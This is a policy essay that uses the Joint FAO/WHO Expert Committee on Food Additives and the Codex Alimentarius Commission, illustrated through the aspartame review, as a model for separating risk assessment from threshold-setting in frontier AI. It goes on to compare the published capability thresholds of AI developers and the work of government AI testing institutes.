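# The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives as a Model for Separating Risk Assessment from Standard-Setting in Frontier AI

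## JECFA, the Codex Commission and the question for AI

The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) is an international committee of scientists who assess the risks of chemicals in food. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), both United Nations agencies, run it jointly. Its members study additives such as sweeteners and preservatives, contaminants such as lead, natural toxins in crops, and traces of veterinary drugs in meat and milk. Governments, not the committee, decide what food may contain, and they adopt international food standards through a separate body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission (the Codex Commission).

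Frontier AI has no settled division of this kind. The companies that build the most capable models mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They also test their own models and let some outside organisations do so. Whether AI would do better with an arrangement like the one for food depends on how well that arrangement has worked, and on whether an AI model is enough like a food additive for the comparison to hold.

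### Two bodies, two jobs

FAO traces JECFA to a 1955 conference on food additives in Geneva, which recommended that the heads of FAO and WHO convene one or more expert committees on chemical additives and their safety. JECFA first met the following year and normally meets twice a year. Some meetings deal with additives, contaminants and natural toxins, others deal with veterinary drug residues, and the experts change with the subject.

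By its 100th meeting, in 2025, JECFA had evaluated over 660 food additives, 2,500 flavourings, 105 enzymes and the residues of 115 veterinary drugs, according to *Contributions of the joint FAO/WHO expert committee on food additives* (2025). FAO's website gives "more than 2600" additives, which appears to be an older count that includes flavourings. WHO published the report of the 100th meeting in November 2025 and that of the 101st, on contaminants, in May 2026.

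For an additive, the most important result is often an acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount of a substance, per kilogram of body weight, that a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. FAO's *Scientific advice* lists FAO, WHO and national governments, but not food companies, as funders of this kind of expert work.

The Codex Commission came later. FAO's governing conference adopted its statutes in 1961 and WHO's assembly did so in 1963, when the Commission first met. It now has 189 members, made up of 188 countries and the European Union, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex*. Its statutes, in the Commission's *Procedural Manual* (2014), give it two aims, to protect consumers' health and to ensure fair practices in the food trade. The second aim gives the Commission, unlike a panel of toxicologists, reasons to care about costs and market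 access.

Industry is also much more closely involved in the Commission's work. Senior officials lead the national delegations, which often include people from companies, consumer groups and universities. International organisations, including non-governmental ones, attend as observers. FAO's *The Commission* explains that observers can argue their case at every stage except the final decision, which only member governments can take.

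### Why a voluntary standard matters

A Codex standard is voluntary and becomes law only where a government writes it into its own food legislation, but trade law gives it weight.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) began in 1995, together with the Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement, which covers measures that protect human, animal and plant health. Governments wanted to stop one another from using health rules as disguised barriers to imports. They needed a common reference for judging those rules, and for food safety they chose the standards of the Codex Commission.

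The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* requires members to presume that a country's limit on a preservative is necessary and lawful if it conforms to the Codex limit. A country may set a stricter limit, but it then needs a scientific case and a risk assessment. If an exporting country has reason to believe that the stricter limit is holding back its goods, it can ask for an explanation, which the importing country must give. When there is too little evidence for a proper risk assessment, a government may adopt a provisional measure, as long as it seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

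A country can therefore lose a trade dispute because of a Codex standard that is not binding. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Trade* gives the example of a WTO case about sardines, brought under a related agreement on technical rules, in which the Codex standard for canned sardines counted as the relevant international standard. Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, objects that Codex standards take away national regulators' discretion even though the standards are formally non-binding.

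The agreement still lets each member government choose its own "appropriate level" of protection, which many governments call the "acceptable level of risk". This is the choice that matters most for the comparison with AI. A government must defend its measures with science, but it does not have to prove scientifically that its citizens should tolerate one level of danger rather than another.

### Hazard, risk and the decision that follows

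A hazard is something that can do harm. Risk is how likely and how serious that harm is, given how much of the hazard people encounter.

In an invented example, a preservative in soft drinks damages the liver in very large doses. That hazard is the same whether or not anyone consumes the preservative. If toxicologists set the ADI at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a child who weighs 20 kilograms can take in 100 milligrams a day. If the drink contains 250 milligrams per litre, a 330-millilitre can holds about 83 milligrams, so the child stays under the ADI with one can a day but exceeds it with two, which contain 165 milligrams. If diet surveys show that one child in twenty drinks two cans a day, the scientists know roughly how many children exceed the ADI and by how much.

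Everything up to this point is risk assessment, the scientific estimate of what harm something can do, how likely the harm is and at what exposure. Somebody still has to decide what to do. A limit of 150 milligrams per litre would bring the intake of the child who drinks two cans down to 99 milligrams, just inside the ADI. It might also make the drink spoil sooner, which matters more in a hot country where few shops have refrigerators. A government could accept the faster spoilage, ask for a warning label, or leave the matter to parents. Choosing among these is risk management, and further liver measurements will not settle the choice. As Moez Sanaa of WHO said at a food safety meeting, "Science will not provide the policy" (Food Safety News, *World Health Organization holds first meeting for food safety community*, 2022). Science informs the decision-maker, in this case Codex.

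The Codex Commission has made this distinction a rule, called functional separation, under which different bodies assess and manage risk. FAO's reasons include protecting the scientific integrity of the assessment and avoiding confusion over who does what. Assessors and managers still consult each other, as the rule allows, because a committee of toxicologists needs to know which substances governments are worried about.

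### The same ideas in frontier AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Anthropic's Claude is an example, and OpenAI and Google build others.

A capability evaluation tests how well such a model can do a task, usually a dangerous one in this context. A tester might place the model in a practice copy of a company's computer network, tell it to steal a particular file, and record how often it succeeds and how much human help it needs.

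A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might commit in advance not to release a model that can guide someone with only basic training in biology through making a dangerous virus, unless the model has strong filters on its answers and tight protection against theft.

A capability evaluation corresponds roughly to the toxicology, and the threshold to the legal limit, but the evaluation mostly measures hazard. A model that can break into a network is hazardous in the way that the preservative is. The risk depends on who can use the model, what the safeguards block and how well the targets defend themselves, and there is no equivalent of a diet survey to measure these factors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating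 misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities change with the prompt, the tools and the software around them.

The term "risk management" can also cause confusion. In the general industrial standards that Ziosi and colleagues work from, it means the whole cycle of planning, identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. Codex uses it only for the decisions. In Codex terms, the assessor identifies and analyses risks, while the standard-setter, as the counterpart of the Codex Commission, sets the criteria for acceptable risk, applies them and orders safeguards.

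In frontier AI, the developer often both assesses the risk and sets the standard. Even the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models leaves many of these decisions to companies. They must decide in advance what levels of risk are acceptable and then stay below them, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains, and in return regulators presume that they comply with the matching articles of the EU's AI Act. This closely resembles the presumption in trade law, except that governments agreed on the limit for food, while here the company that wants to sell the product chooses it.

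### The question and the main answers

Should the people who measure the risks of AI work separately from the people who decide how much risk is acceptable? And should they take no money from the companies whose models they assess?

Those who favour the food arrangement would give measuring and deciding to separate bodies, so that nobody adjusts a finding to fit a decision already made. Others reply that the two jobs cannot be separated, because measuring involves value judgements throughout, or that they should not be, because the people who understand the models best ought to help write the rules. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) is close to this last position, presenting government AI safety institutes, which have technical expertise in the field, as particularly well placed to contribute to international standards. A third group considers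 this separation less important and thinks it matters most whether the assessor depends on the developer for pay, access or future work.

An institution can keep risk assessment separate from standard-setting without being independent of industry, or be independent without keeping the two separate. A private firm that only tests models but depends on fees from developers is an example of the first, and a public institute that takes no company money but both tests models and sets the limits is an example of the second. JECFA is interesting partly because it is supposed to maintain both the separation and the independence.

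### An analogy that few have tried

No published proposal for an AI body seems to use JECFA as its model, so the analogy between JECFA and AI is apparently new.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review that covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions and the existing bodies that inspired them, comes closest to discussing the separation between JECFA and the Codex Commission as a model for AI. It lists the Codex Commission among norm-setting institutions that writers on AI do not yet often cite but that "could be promising to explore". It also reports Sepasspour's proposal for an AI ethics and safety unit inside the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards organisation, inspired by FAO's food safety unit and its early warning system. Neither passage is about keeping scientists and governments apart.

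The review's structure may help to explain the gap. It groups institutions by function, with bodies that build scientific consensus, above all the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), under one heading and bodies that set norms, including the Codex Commission, under another. This is a sensible way to arrange a survey, but it tends to miss pairs of institutions that are of interest because of the link between them.

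Other writers on AI have borrowed from food for different purposes. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, uses the slow harm from traces of lead in food to argue that algorithms will eventually need the kind of regulation that food and drugs have now. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) takes its example from European meat safety, where farmers and abattoirs must share information about risks. People looking for international models mostly turn to other fields. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on WHO's system for reporting epidemics and the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for grading nuclear accidents. A United Nations white paper on AI governance (2024) used the IPCC as a model for scientific assessment and the agencies for aviation, shipping and nuclear energy as models for regulation.

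That white paper also warns that countries took decades to agree on what safety means in aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, and that they still differ on the thresholds for AI. An inspector can check an aeroplane before it flies, but AI systems are diffuse, and some are open-source. The same warning applies to the comparison with food. JECFA has a further advantage over AI assessors because a preservative does not change during the committee's review, and toxicologists broadly agree on how to test it. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus for frontier AI, because the technology changes so fast.

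The comparison can still be useful, but all of this affects what one can hope to learn from it. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of case studies of international institutions, advises worrying less about which institution is the best analogy for AI and more about which functions AI governance needs. That advice is reasonable, even though Microsoft has a stake in the outcome. For JECFA and the Codex Commission, the relevant function is the handover from the scientists who estimate a risk to the governments that decide what to do about it.

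## How a substance passes from JECFA to a Codex standard

Aspartame is a good additive to follow through the system because the calculation is simple and the reasoning is public. It is about 200 times as sweet as sugar, and food companies use it mainly in diet drinks and other low-sugar products. JECFA set an ADI for it in the early 1980s and reviewed the evidence again in 2023.

The Codex Commission leaves the drafting of most standards to specialised committees of government delegates. For additives, the Codex Committee on Food Additives (CCFA) proposes the limits. Its name is easily confused with that of JECFA, whose members are scientists rather than government delegates.

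Two sets of rules govern what passes between CCFA and JECFA. The general set is the *Working Principles for Risk Analysis*, which the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted in 2003. The other set deals specifically with the two committees. Both are in FAO and WHO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023). The changes listed for the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026) don't affect the rules on additives, though they do affect other parts of the manual, including the general procedure for drafting standards.

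### Getting onto JECFA's agenda

A government that wants JECFA to assess or reassess an additive has to get it onto CCFA's priority list. The Codex secretariat sends out a letter asking for proposals, and a working group reviews them during CCFA's session. Kenya chaired that group in April 2026, when CCFA met in Chongqing. According to Leprêtre (2026), CCFA then sent the amended list to the Commission for approval and to the FAO and WHO officials who run JECFA's secretariat.

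When CCFA ranks the candidates, it must consider consumer health, the quality of the available data, the needs of developing countries and whether JECFA could complete the assessment in a reasonable time. It must also consider trade, including how much national laws differ and how much those differences impede trade. CCFA must explain to JECFA why it wants each substance assessed. It may also send JECFA several options for limiting the substance and ask how much each would reduce the risk. CCFA may not substitute its own toxicology for JECFA's, because its later recommendations must be based on JECFA's assessment.

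JECFA's secretariat then draws up the agenda in close contact with CCFA. Additives with only a temporary ADI normally come first, followed by those that already have an ADI but have new information to consider. Additives that JECFA has never evaluated come last. Known trade problems and health emergencies can move a substance up the queue.

The secretariat should also check that there are enough data to work with, but Food Safety, a trade magazine, reported JECFA's disappointment that some additives on CCFA's list for re-evaluation had come without the necessary new data. JECFA meets rarely and on a tight budget, so additives that arrive without data waste limited space on its agenda.

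Aspartame got its place because CCFA asked for a re-evaluation at its 52nd session.

### The evidence and the people who weigh it

JECFA runs no laboratory. Before a meeting, FAO and WHO publish a call for data, and much of the response comes from "sponsors", usually companies that make or sell the substance. For the 2023 review, according to JECFA's *Evaluation of certain food additives* (2023), the sponsors submitted all the unpublished toxicity reports that earlier committees had seen, along with other unpublished studies and a selection of newer articles. The committee also did its own search of the scientific literature, covering December 1981 to May 2023, so companies cannot prevent it from considering published studies.

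Thirteen committee members met in Geneva from 27 June to 6 July 2023, with a larger group of advisers and officials. They first considered what happens to aspartame in the body. Enzymes in the gut break it down completely into two amino acids (phenylalanine and aspartic acid) and a little methanol. Ordinary foods release the same three substances, usually in larger amounts. Because aspartame never reaches distant organs intact, it is less likely to harm them.

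The committee then considered the animal experiments, chiefly a study in which Ishii and colleagues fed rats aspartame for 104 weeks, about as long as rats are useful in such a test. Each group started with 86 males and 86 females and received 0, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Even the highest dose produced no harm that the researchers could attribute to aspartame. Independent pathologists later cut new slides from the preserved tissue and also found no sign that aspartame caused cancer.

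### From rats to cans of drink

Toxicologists call the highest dose without observed harm the no-observed-adverse-effect level. For aspartame, it was 4,000 milligrams per kilogram a day, the top dose in the rat study. JECFA divided it by a safety factor of 100, which its report calls an uncertainty factor. By convention, one factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than rats, and a second allows for differences in sensitivity among people.

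- 4,000 mg per kg ÷ 100 = 40 mg per kg of body weight a day
- 40 mg per kg × 70 kg = 2,800 mg a day for a 70 kg adult
- 2,800 mg ÷ 300 mg per can = about 9 cans, or 2,800 mg ÷ 200 mg per can = 14 cans

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency, announced the 2023 aspartame results jointly with WHO and JECFA. According to the announcement (IARC, 2023), a 70-kilogram adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed the acceptable daily intake (ADI), assuming no aspartame from other food. A 20-kilogram child would reach the ADI after roughly three or four cans.

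An adult who drinks fifteen cans in one afternoon has not necessarily taken a harmful dose. The ADI applies to daily intake over a lifetime, and it is one hundredth of a dose that caused no visible harm in rats. Even the highest dose tested was harmless, so the experiment does not show where harm begins.

However, the result depends heavily on which experiment one trusts. Soffritti and colleagues, working in a single laboratory, reported that aspartame caused cancer in rats and mice. In one of their studies, rats received aspartame from before birth and lived until they died naturally. Mammary cancers appeared in 5.3% of the untreated females, 7.1% of those on 20 milligrams per kilogram a day and 15.7% of those on 100. The 15.7% rate was significantly higher than the rate in the untreated rats and slightly above the 4.0–14.2% the laboratory had previously seen in untreated females.

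JECFA called these results "of uncertain relevance". Such tumours are common in ageing females of that strain, and letting every animal live until it dies naturally makes the sweetener's effects hard to tell from those of old age. The committee also objected that the researchers had combined kinds of blood and lymph cancer that they should have counted separately. It preferred the Ishii study, which came close to today's testing standards, but conceded that none of the cancer studies would fully meet them.

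If JECFA had instead treated 20 milligrams per kilogram as the highest dose without harm and kept the factor of 100, the ADI would have been 0.2 milligrams per kilogram. That is 14 milligrams a day for a 70 kg adult, or about a fourteenth of a can containing 200 milligrams. JECFA gave good reasons for its choice, but a 200-fold difference in the ADI depended on a judgement about the quality of experiments, so it matters a great deal who sits on the committee.

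The studies of people were also mixed. In a French study of about 100,000 participants, those who consumed more aspartame had a 15% higher cancer risk than those who consumed none. The link weakened and lost statistical significance when the analysis included only participants with the best diet records. A European study found 6% more liver cancer for each additional weekly serving of drinks with intense sweeteners, which the committee took to be mostly aspartame. No type of cancer was consistently linked to aspartame across the studies, and the committee could not rule out chance, bias or other differences in how people lived. It found no convincing evidence that aspartame causes cancer in humans and kept the ADI at 0–40 milligrams per kilogram.

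IARC had meanwhile classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic". This is compatible with JECFA's conclusion because IARC classifies hazard, grading the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at all, while JECFA was assessing risk at the amounts people consume.

### Comparing the ADI with what people consume

JECFA is also responsible for estimating exposure, and it should take regional diets into account. For example, Food & Drink Business, an Australian trade publication, reported that the average Australian consumed less than 10% of the ADI for aspartame and the biggest consumers less than 25%, based on the latest estimate from the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand. For a 70 kg adult, 10% is 280 milligrams a day, or roughly one can of diet soft drink, and 25% is 700 milligrams, or between two and four cans.

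In controlled trials, people took up to 75 milligrams per kilogram a day, almost twice the ADI, for as long as 24 weeks without ill effects. This is reassuring about headaches or blood chemistry, but the trials were far too short to detect cancer.

The higher consumers in the French study averaged only about 47 milligrams a day, less than 2% of the ADI for a 70 kg adult. If the link the study reported were causal, staying under the ADI would not protect anyone from it. The gap between people's diets and the ADI is therefore reassuring only if the committee had good reasons for discounting that link.

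### When no safe dose can be found

Setting an ADI assumes a threshold dose below which a substance causes no appreciable harm. Toxicologists do not usually assume a threshold for a substance that causes cancer by damaging DNA, because even a very small dose might add a little risk. JECFA therefore checked whether aspartame damages DNA. Some tests on cells were positive, but mostly at doses that also killed the cells or in studies with weak designs. The better animal tests were negative, and the committee concluded that DNA damage from aspartame was not a concern.

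If JECFA had concluded otherwise, it would have set no ADI, and Codex would have set no limit. If JECFA withdraws an existing ADI, CCFA must remove every permitted use of the additive. If JECFA only makes the ADI temporary, CCFA may keep the permitted uses until JECFA reaches a final view.

That works for an additive because manufacturers can stop adding it, but some contaminants, such as the toxins in peanuts or maize, come from moulds. For these, JECFA often calculates a margin of exposure, which is the dose that causes a small, measurable increase in tumours in animals, divided by the amount people consume. For example, if the animal dose were 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day and the average consumer took in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, the margin would be 200. For heavy consumers who took in 0.004, it would be 50.

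A bigger margin means less cause for concern, but no margin is safe in the way that an intake below the ADI is supposed to be. The European Food Safety Authority generally treats a margin of 10,000 or more as being of low concern, but that too is a convention. JECFA can say that a margin of 50 is worrying. It can also show how contamination varies between batches of food, which helps governments find the lowest level that producers can achieve, but governments still have to decide how much of a harvest they will reject.

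Frontier AI looks more like the mouldy maize than like aspartame, because nobody has established a capability level a hundred times below the point of harm. Even after an evaluator reports how close a model comes to a dangerous ability, someone must still decide whether that is acceptable.

### From an ADI to a limit in food

An ADI covers a person's total daily intake of an additive, so CCFA has to convert it into limits for individual foods, as with the invented preservative in soft drinks. People also get aspartame from yoghurt, desserts and chewing gum, so CCFA has to consider the whole diet when it sets the level for each food.

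The General Standard for Food Additives is the Codex list of which additives may go into which foods and in what amounts. *Food Safety* explains that safety is only one of the standard's four criteria. Manufacturers must also have a justified use for the additive, follow good manufacturing practice and meet specifications for its identity and purity.

The proposer of a new use must send CCFA a summary of JECFA's evaluation, the foods concerned, a maximum level, a technical reason for that level and evidence that total intake will stay safe. The proposer must also explain why the additive will not mislead consumers. If the technical case is inadequate, CCFA asks for more information and drops the proposal if none arrives by its next session. A safe additive can therefore be turned down because nobody has shown a technical need for it.

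CCFA may not endorse a maximum level for an additive until JECFA has completed its risk assessment, set an ADI or similar guidance value, and specified the additive's identity and required purity. This rule is probably the scientists' strongest protection, because delegates have nothing to negotiate over until JECFA has finished, even if their government is eager to get a sweetener on the market.

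A Codex standard normally passes through eight steps:

1. The Commission, or a committee with its later approval, decides to start work.
2. The Codex secretariat arranges a proposed draft.
3. Governments and interested international organisations comment on it, including on how it would affect their economic interests.
4. The committee responsible considers the comments and may change the text.
5. The Commission decides whether to adopt it as a draft standard.
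6. A second round of comments follows.
7. The committee considers the text again.
8. The Commission decides whether to adopt it as a Codex standard.

The Commission can skip the second round by a two-thirds vote if the committee recommends doing so. It can also send a draft back to an earlier step. The scientists have already reported by this stage, so governments can argue openly about economic interests without asking toxicologists to change their figures.

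The case of polyglycerol esters, emulsifiers that help fat and water to mix, shows this part of the process better than aspartame does. JECFA had no new toxicological data, so it kept the ADI at 0–25 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of a dose that had no effect in rats. But it warned that people might be exceeding the ADI. At CCFA's session in April 2026, one member objected that JECFA's estimate of intake was very cautious because it used the maximum permitted levels across 56 categories of food. According to Leprêtre, CCFA revised the permitted levels in various foods in light of JECFA's advice. JECFA left the choice of which foods should contain less of the emulsifiers to CCFA, which did not change the ADI.

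The Commission makes the final decision. It tries to do so by consensus, although it has voted on a few bitterly disputed substances. About 600 delegates from 119 member countries attended its July 2026 session, according to *Codex Alimentarius*, a law firm's account in Tomorrow's Food and Feed. They adopted all of CCFA's proposed changes to maximum levels and approved its new priority list for JECFA.

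### The rules that keep the two jobs apart

Paragraph 9 of the Working Principles contains the central rule, functional separation, which is meant to protect scientific integrity, keep roles clear and reduce conflicts of interest. The paragraph adds that interaction between the two sides is "essential for practical application". For instance, CCFA can return to JECFA with a more specific question if the first answer does not settle the matter, but nothing in the rules lets CCFA rewrite JECFA's answer.

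The separation applies to the committees, but the same person can assess risks in one job and represent a government that manages them in another. Four of JECFA's thirteen members in 2023 worked for government bodies, including the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates food additives. The chair of CCFA's 2026 session was the deputy director of China's national centre for food safety risk assessment.

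#### Who chooses the assumptions

Assessors often have to make choices that the science does not settle, such as whether to base an exposure estimate on average consumers or on those who consume the most. The guidelines for these choices are called risk assessment policy, and paragraphs 13 to 16 of the Working Principles make the managers responsible for it. The managers should set the policy before the assessment starts, after consulting the assessors and all other interested parties. They should also give the assessors as clear a mandate as possible and, where necessary, ask them how different decisions would change the risk.

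Choosing assumptions before the assessment makes it harder to pick them for the sake of the result, because nobody can be sure which assumption will favour which product until the assessment is done.

The best examples come from contaminants. Codex has split its former committee on additives and contaminants in two, and the new contaminants committee has a detailed policy on exposure. Under that policy, a food counts as a significant source of a contaminant if it supplies about 10% of the tolerable intake in one of the regional diets that JECFA uses, or about 5% in two or more. Governments chose these figures, which toxicology does not dictate, and JECFA does the calculations.

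The 2023 manual contains no comparable policy document for additives. JECFA has only an instruction to keep using its established process for setting ADIs. The factor of 100, which is partly a choice about how careful to be, therefore rests more on scientific convention than on an explicit decision by governments. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement, because a division of labour that looks complete on paper can still leave an important value judgement with the scientists.

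#### Who may sit on the committee

Under paragraph 18, FAO and WHO should choose experts openly, for their expertise, experience and independence from the interests involved. The record should include a public declaration of any potential conflict of interest. Everyone on the 2023 panel filled in a declaration form, and JECFA's secretariat reported no conflicts. Critics have since disputed that conclusion.

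The same paragraph calls for effective participation by experts from different parts of the world, including developing countries. The 2023 panel did poorly on this point. All thirteen members came from Europe, North America or Australia, although the advisers included scientists from Brazil and China.

#### What happens to doubt and disagreement

Assessors should state their assumptions and uncertainties at each step, in numbers where the science allows it. Paragraph 25 requires their report to record any minority opinions, and makes managers responsible for "resolving the impact of uncertainty on the risk management decision". If the data leave open whether a dose is harmless or slightly harmful, assessors should describe the uncertainty and let governments decide how cautious to be.

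An ADI does not fit this rule perfectly, because JECFA has already dealt with much of the uncertainty by dividing by 100 before CCFA receives the figure of 40 milligrams per kilogram. The rules partly make up for this by requiring JECFA to explain its assumptions, including the defaults it uses to cover gaps in knowledge, so that a government can at least see how much caution the figure contains.

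Under paragraph 10, if there are signs of a danger to health but the data are insufficient, the Commission should not write a standard. It can instead consider another kind of text, such as a code of practice, if the available evidence supports it.

#### Trade and "other legitimate factors"

JECFA should not discuss how its findings would affect trade or anything else outside public health. Under the rules for its agenda, trade can affect which substances JECFA studies first, but it is not supposed to affect the findings.

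Unlike JECFA, CCFA and the Commission may consider more than the risk assessment, as long as they do so openly. The Commission's 1995 *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science* allows for "other legitimate factors" that bear on consumers' health or fair trade. If CCFA relies on such a factor, it must name it and give its reasons, and it cannot present a commercial compromise as a toxicological finding.

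Criteria that the Commission added in 2001 further limit which factors Codex can consider. Countries must be able to accept a factor worldwide, or across a region if the standard is regional, so a government's concern may be legitimate at home and still not count in Codex. Delegates may raise practical limits on production, transport and storage, especially in developing countries, but they should support economic and trade concerns with figures. None of these factors may alter the scientific basis of the decision or create an unjustified barrier to trade.

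Governments can agree on how much health protection people need but still disagree about such factors. A country may then decline to accept the standard, and the others can adopt it.

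## Who tests frontier AI models and who sets the thresholds now

In frontier AI, the developer does most of the jobs that Codex divides among CCFA, JECFA and the Commission. It decides which dangers to test for, runs most of the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether to release the model. Governments outside the European Union have taken over few of these decisions. Outside evaluators have taken on more of the testing, especially since September 2026, when the heads of several developers called for outsiders to work inside their companies.

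### Developers write their own thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Under this promise, each company chooses its own thresholds. Anthropic sets them in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework.

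In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues) compared the thresholds of these three companies. It also cites a count by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Of twelve published company policies, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

The biological thresholds are the easiest to compare, because each company has one for attackers with modest skills or resources. In July 2026 the wording was as follows:

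- Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".
- OpenAI's "High" threshold is the ability to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating "known biological or chemical threats". The comparison is with what they could do using the tools of 2021.
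- Google DeepMind's threshold is the ability to give "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", leading to "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Uplift" is the extra ability that attackers get from the model.

The two thresholds can lead an assessor to different answers, although they sound alike. Suppose a model helps a novice make a known toxin that the novice could not have made with the search engines and textbooks available in 2021. That probably meets OpenAI's threshold. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, the assessor must also estimate how many people would try to make the toxin and how much harm they would do. In Codex terms, OpenAI's threshold is therefore mostly about hazard, and Google DeepMind's is about risk.

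The companies have also reached different conclusions. Anthropic declared its threshold crossed for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, provisionally and as a precaution, and did the same for later models. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its "High" threshold but treated it as if it had. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. This may be because Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous than the other models or because Google DeepMind was less cautious. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the companies often rely on internal tests that nobody else can run.

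### A threshold without a fixed test

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy named in advance the evaluations that would show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.2, from April 2026, no longer does. A developer should instead make "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic then uses the system card, the report that accompanies a new model, to announce whether the model has crossed the threshold.

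Anthropic can decide what its results mean after seeing them, whereas Codex prescribes that risk managers settle the assumptions before the assessment starts.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold quoted above. A higher threshold covers models that significantly help expert-backed teams towards weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, at face value, "many models already" provide significant help of this kind, but called that "a very literal reading". It concluded that Opus 4.7 did not pass the higher threshold and said it would probably revise the wording.

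Anthropic has a reasonable case for flexibility because tests of AI models go out of date quickly. The best models now score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so a threshold tied to it would no longer distinguish one strong model from another. A careful argument about the actual danger could be more informative than an outdated test. JECFA also relied on judgement when it decided which rat study of aspartame to trust, but unlike Anthropic, it does not sell the product it assesses.

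Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. An earlier version of its policy left the matter open, and version 3.0 dropped it. Anterola and colleagues show the effect with two models from April 2026. In a 32-step practice attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for hacking, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Mythos Preview's higher success rate triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy.

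Anthropic also took precautions, limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. But outsiders could have predicted only OpenAI's response from the company's published framework, and they could have complained if OpenAI had done nothing.

### A proposed common minimum

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold that applies to every company, with a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter ones. For misuse, they start from expected harm:

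expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI and take the difference. For example, suppose criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm becomes $225 million, and AI accounts for $125 million of it.

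For hacking as a whole, they estimate, for illustration, that public access to the most capable models would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure California and New York use to define catastrophic damage. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut the exposure to about 1.5% of what public access creates, for instance by checking who its customers are and monitoring what they do.

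These figures are much less certain than an ADI. They start from the total cost of cybercrime without AI, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and many of the other inputs are the researchers' own guesses. The $1 billion in California's law applies to a single incident, while the researchers' estimate is an annual total. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders also use AI, but the headline estimate doesn't account for that defence. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from these crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. That is still far above $1 billion, so the finding about public access is more reliable than any of the dollar amounts.

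The proposed minimum does not depend on the dollar estimate. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model could complete the whole 32-step attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. Every test would use the same software and computing budget, because models succeed more often when they can run for longer. Testers would also have to set the number of attempts in advance. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, so a tester who could keep trying or stop early could greatly influence the result.

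For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decline to propose a numerical threshold because there is too little evidence. Existing tests mostly cover knowledge and planning, and there are no agreed tests for the practical stages, such as stabilising and spreading a pathogen. It is therefore unclear how much difference a model that answers expert questions well would make to someone who can't do the laboratory work. A standard-setter could not fill this gap in risk assessment by choosing a stricter threshold.

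The third area is the use of AI to speed up AI research. The proposal is to watch the pace of progress and treat a clear break from the earlier trend as the warning sign.

Outsiders could already check the hacking threshold, at least partly, but Anterola and colleagues find no existing body that could enforce it by requiring the necessary audits across companies and imposing consequences.

### Government testers need the developer's consent

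Two government bodies do work that resembles JECFA's. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. Both have technical staff who test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and both get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers.

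The British institute's tests can be demanding. It ran the evaluation in which Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack, and it recorded a 73% score on expert-level hacking exercises and the discovery of a previously unknown software flaw. But the British government gave the institute no statutory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model, set a threshold or delay a release. The American centre is not a regulator either.

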